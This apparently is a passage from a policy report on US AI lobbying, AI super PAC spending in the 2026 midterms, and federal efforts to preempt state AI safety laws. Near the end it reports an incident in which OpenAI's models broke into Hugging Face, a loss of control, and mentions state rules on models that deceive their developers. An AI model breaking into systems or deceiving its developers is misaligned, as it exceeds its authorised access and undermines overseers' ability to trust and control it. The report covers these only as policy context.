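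That coalition is durable because there will be unlicensed companies to sue for years. Bartz class members can also bring claims over Claude's output, and some of them consider the payment small compensation for a continuing threat (Veltman 2026, *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*). Those authors may remain hostile to AI whatever the companies pay, since money for an old book doesn't protect sales of the next one.

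Companies that earn their income from copyright catalogs have different interests, especially if a license pays them a share of the AI company's revenue. A catalog owner might still support a law that requires safety tests, which would cost it nothing, but it would have more to lose from a rule that kept the licensed model off the market.

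## From 2022: what lobbying and campaign-spending records show

Rightsholders and AI companies that face each other in court also lobby the legislators who could change the law in dispute. The number of registered lobbyists in Washington working on AI rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 3,570 in 2025, and in 2026 AI money also went into congressional elections. Public records show fairly well who is spending but reveal much less about what they want.

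### What a lobbying report contains

Federal lobbyists in the United States must report their client, the lobbyists involved, the subjects and the amount of money each quarter. The form's list of broad subjects, such as taxes, trade and defense, does not include AI, so lobbyists mention it in a free-text box. They do not have to split the money by subject. If a company reports $2.4 million and lists copyright, tax and cloud computing, outsiders cannot tell how much went to copyright.

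Totals can also include the same money twice, because lobbying firms report their fees as income and their clients report the same fees as spending. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* counts only the larger figure for each organization, which gives a total of $5.33 billion for all subjects in 2025. Adding the two sets of reports together would give $6.16 billion.

### How many people lobby on AI

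The most detailed count comes from Public Citizen, the consumer group that joined the suit against the whole AI industry. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House records for AI, data centers and autonomous vehicles and found 3,570 lobbyists, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, compared with 11 percent in 2022. The count includes anyone who mentioned AI even once, and gives them the same weight as lobbyists who worked on nothing else. It also misses some people, since someone who lobbied for data centers may have written only "energy infrastructure".

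Many lobbyists work for several clients, so this count treats each pairing of a lobbyist with a client separately. There were 6,110 pairings in 2025, 82 percent of them for corporations and their trade groups. Software and services companies had 1,448 of the corporate pairings, or about 29 percent, followed by media and entertainment with 434 and financial services with 382. The media category includes Google and Meta as well as News Corp and Netflix, so the split by industry does not separate companies that train on copyrighted works from companies that own them.

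OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 774 organizations with AI lobbyists in 2025, more than five times as many as in 2020, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. Public Citizen counted 1,024 for the same year, so the total depends heavily on the method. Both counts include many clients with little interest in how the government regulates AI. Lockheed Martin, for instance, listed AI in the same entry as hypersonic missiles and the F-35 aircraft.

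The best-known figure for AI lobbying is $53 million, lobbying firms' AI-related revenue in the first quarter of 2026. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that this was 36 percent more than a year earlier. Bloomberg Government's analysis of earlier quarters counted all the income on any report that mentioned AI or a related term, including "robotics" and "smart glasses", and left out spending on companies' own lobbyists (*AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, 2025). If the 2026 analysis did the same, the $53 million overstates firms' income from AI work and omits in-house lobbying. It would include the $490,000 that Anthropic paid outside firms that quarter, but not the other $1.1 million or so that the company spent.

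The growth rate is also doubtful. A 36 percent rise to $53 million implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, but the earlier analysis found only $92 million for the first three quarters, an average of less than $31 million per quarter. Either AI lobbying fell sharply in the middle of 2025, which no other count suggests, or the method changed.

### What the AI companies list

Individual reports are more informative about framing than the totals, which cover all of a company's federal lobbying. The table draws on two Axios summaries of the 2026 filings, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), except for Microsoft's first-quarter total, which comes from Oprysko.

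| Company | January to March | April to June | Subjects reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | Privacy, encryption, children's safety, copyright, chips, workforce training, AI transparency, energy |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | Children's safety, copyright, chips, workforce training |
| Microsoft | $2.4 million | $2.69 million | Education, tax, trade, children's safety, patents, cloud computing, copyright |
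| Anthropic | $1.6 million | Nearly $2 million | National security, procurement, export controls, energy, cybersecurity, AI safety standards |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million | Copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure, privacy |

Four of the five companies listed copyright and three listed children's safety. Only Anthropic's summary mentions AI safety standards, although Axios adds that all the major labs were following government work on them. Meta and Google listed workforce training, which requires less of employers than the other policies in the labor debate.

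Anthropic's list looks the most relevant to catastrophic risk, but part of it concerns the company's own problems. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, which explains the entries on procurement and acceptable use. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and its newest models went offline. By then, the "export controls" entry covered those restrictions as well as keeping advanced chips from China.

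Lobbying spending kept rising in the third quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company.

### Creative industries, unions and advocacy groups

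The creative industries can match the AI labs in number of Washington lobbyists. Netflix had 30 AI lobbyists in 2025, and Comcast, which owns Universal's film studio, had 29. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the roughly 30 clients with the most AI lobbyists in Public Citizen's report. The Association of American Publishers and Disney have hired the firm of Bob Goodlatte, a former chairman of the House committee that handles copyright.

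*Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024) sorted the clients that lobbied on AI in 2023 into 17 industries. Technology companies had 699 lobbyists, compared with 425 for advocacy groups, 235 for media companies and 79 for unions. The total across all industries was 3,410 lobbyist-client pairings. The advocacy category does not separate groups worried about face recognition from those worried about pathogens.

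The groups differ more in money than in numbers. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which lobbies on surveillance and biased algorithms among many other subjects, reported $1.8 million for all of 2025. Meta spent almost four times that in the first three months of 2026. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund reported $50,000. OpenSecrets found that groups concerned with AI risk, civil rights and democracy typically spend in the low six figures or less, compared with Microsoft's $10.1 million. Olson would have predicted this for diffuse interests, though the union figure is low for organizations that can compel their members to pay. Unions may have been putting their money into contracts and state laws instead.

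### A count that nobody seems to have made

No published study appears to sort AI lobbying reports by framing. A small version would take two people a few days:

1. Choose one quarter and download every report that mentions AI from the Senate's database, using search terms fixed in advance.
2. Draw 200 reports at random.
3. Have each person separately mark every report as property, labor, privacy, safety or other, going only by the words in the free-text box. A report can have several marks, and catastrophic risk should have a separate mark from children's safety.
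4. Publish the marks, the search terms and the share of reports on which the two people disagreed.

With 200 reports, a result near 50 percent would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. The count would show how often lobbyists mention each kind of harm, but not how much they spend on it or which side they take. OpenAI and a book publisher can both write "copyright" even though OpenAI wants to train on copyrighted work for free and the publisher wants a license fee.

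### Lobbying in Brussels

The EU's records are even less specific. Organizations estimate their annual lobbying costs in a transparency register, and officials disclose some of their meetings. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, used the register to estimate that businesses spend at least €381.7 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up 7.8 percent from a year earlier. Hürriyet Daily News' *From potato chips to silicon chips* reports these figures and lists digital, banking and energy as the biggest-spending sectors. Spending has risen by almost half since 2020, according to BRF's *Unternehmen geben deutlich mehr Geld für EU-Lobbyarbeit aus*.

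That sum covers every subject from farming to bank capital, so it is not a European equivalent of the $53 million. Meeting counts are a little more informative. According to Andersen (2026), *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*, the *Financial Times* compared the register with meeting records and found that Google had met EU policymakers 302 times since the 2024 European election, Apple 257 times and Amazon 239. No European company had as many meetings. Google's total is about eleven a month.

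Meeting records, such as those in the register, show who met but not what anyone asked for. The public learned what OpenAI wanted from the AI Act because the Commission had to release the company's white paper.

### Whether the lobbying worked

Tanglis and O'Grady's data cannot establish their claim that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Congress passes few major laws on any subject, and companies hire lobbyists when they expect regulation, so the threat of new rules could equally have caused the surge. The companies' lobbyists also failed to get a ban on state AI laws through the Senate in 2025. Some clients aren't lobbying for or against a particular law. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Oprysko, said that much of the work is helping companies understand what is coming. Other clients want to sell software to the government.

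Written comments to federal agencies offer a better chance of seeing influence, because anyone can compare them with the final rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI to test whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. It found that businesses offered less evidence than other commenters in documents of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

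This is evidence against one route to capture, but companies may persuade officials in meetings instead. Earlier research reviewed by Tran and colleagues is mixed. Some studies found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Another examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text.

### The campaign groups

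Companies and their executives can also try to influence who gets elected. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. Three sets of super PACs spent heavily on the issue of AI in the 2026 midterms. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes their funders and results.

| Groups | Main funders | What they want | General election |
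|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and its affiliates | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Light regulation and one national law in place of state laws | Lost all three competitive races they chose, won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First and its affiliates | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and some of its researchers | Binding safety rules for frontier developers | Their Democrats won, their Republicans mostly lost |
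| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, two unions of teachers and professors, Democratic donors | To make AI companies' money a liability for candidates | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Leading the Future received $125 million but left much of it unspent. By Gage's count, AI super PACs had spent $72.3 million by November 6, including $44.4 million by groups that want stricter rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts their spending at $79 million, based on a different tracker.

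Nearly all of the money that nonprofits and companies spend on lobbying is on the side of no regulation, but not all of the election money is. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the imbalance in October when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

Most of the money for safety rules came from a company that those rules would cover. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that passes money to super PACs and need not name its donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gifts could not pay for election work, but outsiders have no good way to check how the nonprofit kept the money separate. The people at risk from a catastrophe therefore have an organized ally of the kind Yandle described, but Anthropic might withdraw its support if they asked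 for a rule that stopped it from releasing a model.

Unions helped fund the third set of groups, so labor and safety campaigners had some of the same opponents. Gage lists no campaign money from AI ethics organizations, and none of the guide's six factions is a group of rightsholders.

### Advertisements that left out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates also backed a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with advertisements that took opposite sides on Trump.

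Campaigning on issues other than AI is sensible, since most voters care more about Trump than about model testing. New members of Congress who win this way may feel indebted to a donor, but they cannot claim a mandate for a position on AI that voters never heard about.

### One primary and a Democratic wave

The largest fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. The two main networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, more than 40 percent of the $50.7 million that Sledge counted in all the primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future showed that it could help defeat a particular legislator, but the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation.

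Afterwards the networks became cautious. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A group that puts money into safe seats can claim a high success rate without changing anything. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that was the model for the AI groups. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 92 percent of its races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

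The same caution applies to the groups that did well. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in November, and nine of the ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans. A forecaster who knew only each candidate's party would have predicted nearly all the results in the races Gage describes. The exceptions include Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska whom Public First supported. Public First also backed Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. He won the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, but a Democrat was always going to win there.

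In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, because someone who dislikes data centers can truthfully tell a pollster that the issue mattered, even if they have always voted Democratic and would have done so anyway. Hashim still thinks the new Congress is much more likely to pass strong AI laws.

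Voters gave their clearest verdict on AI when they opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. The measures did not address copyright, privacy or what models can do, but they may affect the pace of AI more than the lawsuits have. Goldman Sachs warned that short-term bans on construction could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in US data center capacity. If that happened, developers would have less computing power for training in the United States than they had planned, though they could build elsewhere. The bans would not require them to test the models they still trained.

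## 2025 and 2026: which concerns survived the push to override state AI laws

Most American rules on AI come from the states. Since 2025, Republican leaders and much of the AI industry have tried to cancel or replace those rules through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A preemption measure usually has carve-outs, subjects it leaves to the states. Politicians offer carve-outs to groups that might otherwise block the measure, so the carve-outs are a fairly good guide to which framings have political protection.

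### The 99 to 1 vote

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. Originally, the ban would have lasted ten years. Its supporters later tied it to federal money, so a state could keep regulating AI if it gave up certain subsidies for broadband and AI infrastructure. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) traces the idea to a May hearing held by Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. At that hearing, Sam Altman told Cruz it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules.

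Opponents came from both parties. They included 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* (Blackburn, 2025). The governors were defending their states' right to make laws. A group of parents whose children had died after online harms also appealed to the Senate. One of them was Megan Garcia, the Florida mother who had sued Character.AI.

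*What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of statements published by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, shows how varied the other opponents were. A coalition of more than 130 organizations worked on children's safety, consumer protection and responsible innovation. A union of 40,000 dockworkers feared automation in the ports, and a road safety group wanted states to keep their rules on self-driving cars. The Writers Guild of America East told its members to call their senators. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safety rules, based its argument on the laws that protect children and performers, and did not mention catastrophe.

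### How Blackburn's compromise collapsed

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, came close to saving the ban. Her state's country music industry had championed the ELVIS Act, a Tennessee law that restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. On the weekend before the vote, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and performers' voices. According to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, she abandoned the deal less than 24 hours later and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole ban.

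The exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The coalition of 130 organizations pointed out that laws written to deal with AI burden AI by design. A law against copying singers' voices, for example, restricts voice generators and hardly anything else, so a company could have argued that the exemption did not apply. Blackburn said the wording was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

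Cruz claimed that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed. He had an interest in blaming her, but one of his opponents, Jim Steyer of the children's group Common Sense Media, partly agreed. Steyer, who heads the group, said that hours before the vote the ban had looked as if it might survive. The 99 to 1 margin therefore exaggerates the opposition. Once the deal had failed, even Cruz voted to remove the ban, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

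Blackburn explained her decision by citing copyright infringement, copied voices, sexual images of children and the lack of a federal privacy law. She did not cite weapons or loss of control, but the vote also helped states that were worried about those dangers. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk, less than three months later, and New York's RAISE Act became law that December. The vote allowed California to pass its law without giving up the subsidies, though it might have passed the law even if that meant losing them.

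### The executive order of December 2025

Republican leaders next tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill. They dropped it in December 2025 after parents, faith leaders, unions and state lawmakers objected, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Trump then signed an executive order on December 11.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump told federal agencies to pressure the states. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws, and states with a law on the list were to lose some broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override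 conflicting state rules. Trump's advisers had to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

The order exempted three subjects from that draft law: child safety, data center infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. It said a national framework should respect copyright, but it had no exemption for creators, workers, privacy or catastrophic risk. The exemptions applied only to the proposed legislation, so they did not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

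State safety laws were especially vulnerable because the Commerce Department had to look for laws that might violate the First Amendment by making developers disclose information. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure, so the concessions that had made them acceptable to governors also made them easier for the federal government to challenge. Later that month xAI used the same free-speech argument against AB 2013, California's law on training data.

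Privacy campaigners have fought the order even though it does not single out privacy laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal move to preempt state AI laws since December 2025 and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

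### Five measures compared

Trump's advisers published their recommendations to Congress on March 20, 2026. The topics included harm to children, scams, data centers and national security, according to DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The section on creators in the White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for protection against AI output that infringes their work. The framework leaves the courts to decide whether training on copyrighted works is legal.

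Blackburn had released her own draft bill, the Trump America AI Act, two days earlier. The law firm Alston & Bird found that it broadly matched the White House's priorities but differed on copyright, developers' liability, and Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Blackburn wanted to repeal Section 230. The table compares these measures with the Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, and with a bill that senators were negotiating in September.

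| Measure | Creators | Children | Workers | Privacy | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | General support for copyright, no carve-out | Carve-out for state laws | No carve-out | No carve-out | No carve-out, and pressure on disclosure laws |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Protection from infringing output; courts decide on training | Federal protections | Training and education | Mainly children's data | Attention to national security |
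| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Unlicensed training is not fair use; control over digital replicas | New duties for online services | Reports on AI layoffs | Mainly protections for minors | Duties for frontier developers |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Copyright law stays; state training-data law goes | General laws stay; some chatbot laws in doubt | General labor laws stay; notice of AI layoffs | General privacy laws stay; some rules on automated decisions in doubt | Audits, reports and fines replace state laws |
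| Senate talks, September 2026 | Nothing reported | Separate legislation | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Duty of care and a power to block releases |

Children have the most consistent protection. Copyright is already federal law, so a ban on state AI laws would not have affected authors' suits against Anthropic or OpenAI, but creators would have lost state laws on copied voices and on the disclosure of training data. Workers and privacy campaigners depend mostly on general laws, which most of these proposals would leave in place, but they have won few exemptions for rules written specifically for AI.

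### What the June draft would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Obernolte had supported the 2025 ban and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Trahan agreed because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

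The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State laws have a similar definition but require the harm to come from a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft leaves out this condition. If a model helped with ten attacks that each injured six people, the total of 60 could therefore meet the draft's threshold.

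Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have these main duties:

1. They would publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models' weights and manage risks from models they use internally.
2. They would publish a report on each new model before or when they release it.
3. They would report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the testing institute announced in 2023, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger.
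4. Within a year of the law's passage, and every six months after that, they would hire an auditor licensed by CAISI to check their compliance and judge whether their precautions were adequate.

The audits would be more independent than those in Illinois, because CAISI could set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke an auditor's license. Auditors would have access to unredacted documents. CAISI's annual budget would rise from $15 million to as much as $100 million, which could pay for many more expert staff.

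The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, complains that xAI meets the requirements of California's law by publishing a bare, general framework, and sees no realistic way for the state to demand more.

But Bullock found serious gaps. CAISI could penalize a company for failing to hire an auditor, but it is unclear whether the company would have to act if the auditor found its precautions inadequate. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) defines acceptable precautions partly by a model's anticipated benefits, so an auditor might accept more risk from a more useful model. The bill would protect employees who reported a violation of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law.

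Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it lasted, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million. This is more than California's law clearly allows for a single continuing violation. But Anthropic's revenue was about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum daily fine would be roughly half a percent of that.

### Which state laws would fall

In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and would preempt California's training-data law, AB 2013, and part of another California law on marking AI-generated images, sound and video. Roll Call pointed out that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and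 preempting it. In both cases the state law stops applying, but the safety laws would have a federal replacement, while the training-data law would not.

Trahan's office objected to AB 2013 because it applies to developers of every size, including start-ups and open-source projects. That is a good reason to exempt small developers, but not OpenAI and xAI. Safety advocates did better than rightsholders in this draft, because the federal reports on new models would cover intended uses and risks, but a novelist could not learn from them whose books the company had used.

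The effect on other state laws is harder to predict. The draft would preserve general laws on copyright, labor, civil rights and consumer privacy, along with product liability claims and laws on the use of AI after its release. California's suit against OpenAI would probably survive because it rests on consumer protection and nuisance law, but the state could no longer rely on a breach of SB 53.

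Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does, not only at what it claims to regulate. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. Similarly, if a state banned companies from offering children a chatbot that encourages self-harm, and companies could comply only by retraining the model, a judge might decide that the law regulated AI development.

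On this reading, the draft would almost certainly override a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, Colorado's law on automated decisions, and some of California's privacy regulations on such decisions. Employees in California would lose some of their protection from automatic dismissal. The draft would also block laws that states might pass over the next three years in response to more capable models, and Bullock considers this the greater loss.

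### Objections and the sponsors' reply

Brad Carson, ARI's president, called the preemption of state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the preemption. He argued that a national standard should protect people at least as well as the state laws it overrides, and said that states were doing far more for children and consumers. Safety advocates were thus defending laws sought by other groups as well as their own.

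Labor leaders Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The draft would require employers to give 60 days' notice when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, and to estimate the share of lost jobs it accounted for. But notice would not prevent the layoffs, and the unions would lose the chance to win stronger rules on AI development from friendly state legislatures.

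J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said the duties would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, accused the sponsors of trading away laws on children, civil rights and consumers for nothing. The audits had some value, but the new federal duties mostly concerned catastrophic risk, so they offered almost nothing to the groups Haworth named. The industry group NetChoice warned that auditors might expose trade secrets.

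The sponsors replied that the preemption was narrow and temporary. Trahan's office stressed that general laws would survive, that state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, and that the three-year limit would force Congress to revisit the issue. Shared enforcement is a useful safeguard if the federal government loses interest in enforcing the rules, but the Washington Examiner reports that federal lawyers could halt a state's case by filing their own.

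### A narrower bill and the July break-in

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which revised the parts of the draft involving the Commerce Department. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026), coverage now depends on how much a developer spends on AI research. Unlike most of SB 53, the bill could therefore cover a company with little revenue.

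The bill also overrode fewer state laws, which won over much of the safety movement. *What They're Saying*, a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, quotes Bullock, who had opposed the June draft as written, calling the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". The youth group Encode also thought it was a clear improvement. Press releases select praise, and two of the organizations quoted promote independent auditing. No union or rightsholder organization appears in the release.

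The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supported the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. That demand is sensible because, under the June draft, developers would have had a year to hire their first licensed auditor, and the Commerce Department would have needed time to write its rules. If state laws lapsed as soon as the president signed the bill, the public could have less protection in the meantime.

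The bill came out the same week people learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor from Indiana, cited the break-in as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the sponsors had already been revising the bill for seven weeks and had been worried about Mythos since the spring, so the break-in can explain only part of their interest.

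The break-in did show that the June draft got an important detail right. Unlike SB 53, the draft would have made a loss of control reportable even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident. But the draft left out SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers.

After July, some legislators wanted stronger federal powers over AI. By September, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, were promoting a bill that would require a "kill switch" for powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order them shut down. Republican leaders had not changed their minds. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves, while Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and said a strong president was the only guardrail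 AI needed.

### The Senate plan to block releases

The most ambitious proposal came from negotiations between Cruz, the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, who had the power to schedule a vote. They discussed a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

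A power to block releases would do more to prevent a catastrophe than anything in the state laws, but much would depend on details the senators had not settled or published. The power would do little if a company could release its model while its court challenge was pending. Senators also disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, whereas Tillis, who was not one of the three negotiators, thought regulation should start with the industry.

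This plan would also override state AI laws, so although senators were willing to protect people from dangerous models after the break-in, they were still unwilling to preserve the states' power to do so.

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that the talks had reached a standstill. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January 2027. No agreement had become public by early December 2026. Unless both houses pass a bill before the new Congress begins, the sponsors will have to start again.

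They would then face a Democratic majority. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, is the natural choice to replace him as chair. She opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is weak, and wants independent testing. She has published her own framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A stricter bill may therefore have a better chance in the Senate, but Trump could still veto it.

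### Did popular causes protect safety laws?

In 2025, concerns about other AI harms clearly helped protect the states' power to regulate dangerous models, which few senators were discussing. The states kept that power because a general ban on state AI laws threatened parents, musicians, dockworkers and governors at the same time. Safety advocates could not have won over 17 Republican governors by talking about pathogens. They and the other opponents of the ban only had to agree that states should be free to make AI policy, even if they disagreed about what it should achieve.

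The same events show how fragile this protection was. Blackburn was ready to accept a five-year ban if it spared children and performers, and she withdrew from the deal with Cruz because the exemptions had a loophole. She might have stayed in if he had offered exemptions without one. She also said in 2025 that states should keep their powers until Congress passed laws on children's safety and online privacy, so Congress could remove much of her reason for resisting preemption by passing those laws.

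Politicians have since tried to deal with the popular causes separately. The December order exempted child safety laws but put pressure on disclosure laws. In the summer of 2026 Cruz canceled a committee session on AI to concentrate on child safety legislation. He may have been trying to divide the coalition, but child safety bills are also easier to pass. Either way, a parents' group that gets its own law has less reason to use its influence on SB 53.

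Popular causes therefore protect safety laws well against a broad ban on state AI laws, but much less well against a measure that overrides only the rules on catastrophic risk. Supporters of those causes would lose nothing from the narrower measure, so they would have no strong reason to fight it. Public First and other campaigners for safety rules now have their own money, but they would have to win that fight largely by themselves.

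Narrow preemption could still make people safer if the federal duties were good enough. Bullock argues that most safety advocates would trade state safety laws for strong federal ones, and that groups such as child safety campaigners might then stay neutral. The broad preemption in the June draft made this trade impossible because those groups would have had to give up their own laws for others' benefit. Their resistance protected the state safety laws, but it also helped delay a federal framework that, despite its gaps, would have required more of developers than any state does.
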